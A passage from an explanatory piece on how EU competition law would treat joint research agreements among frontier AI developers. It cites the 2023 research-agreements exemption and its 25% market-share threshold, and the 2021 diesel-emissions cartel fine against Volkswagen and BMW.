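An American exemption wouldn't protect companies in the European Union, whose ban on anticompetitive agreements also covers foreign companies that sell there. EU law, like American law, treats joint research fairly generously. Felstead quotes the EU's 2023 regulation on research agreements, which says that cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the parties contribute complementary skills or assets. The regulation automatically exempts joint research between competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25% and they all get full access to the results. Several frontier developers together could well exceed that share, and they would then have to show that their agreement's benefits justified any harm to competition.

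Agreements to hold back a technology are as legally risky in Europe as in the United States. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The three companies' engineers had met regularly to discuss the technology, and the companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other cooperation, such as agreeing on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and jointly developing software to control the fluid's dose.
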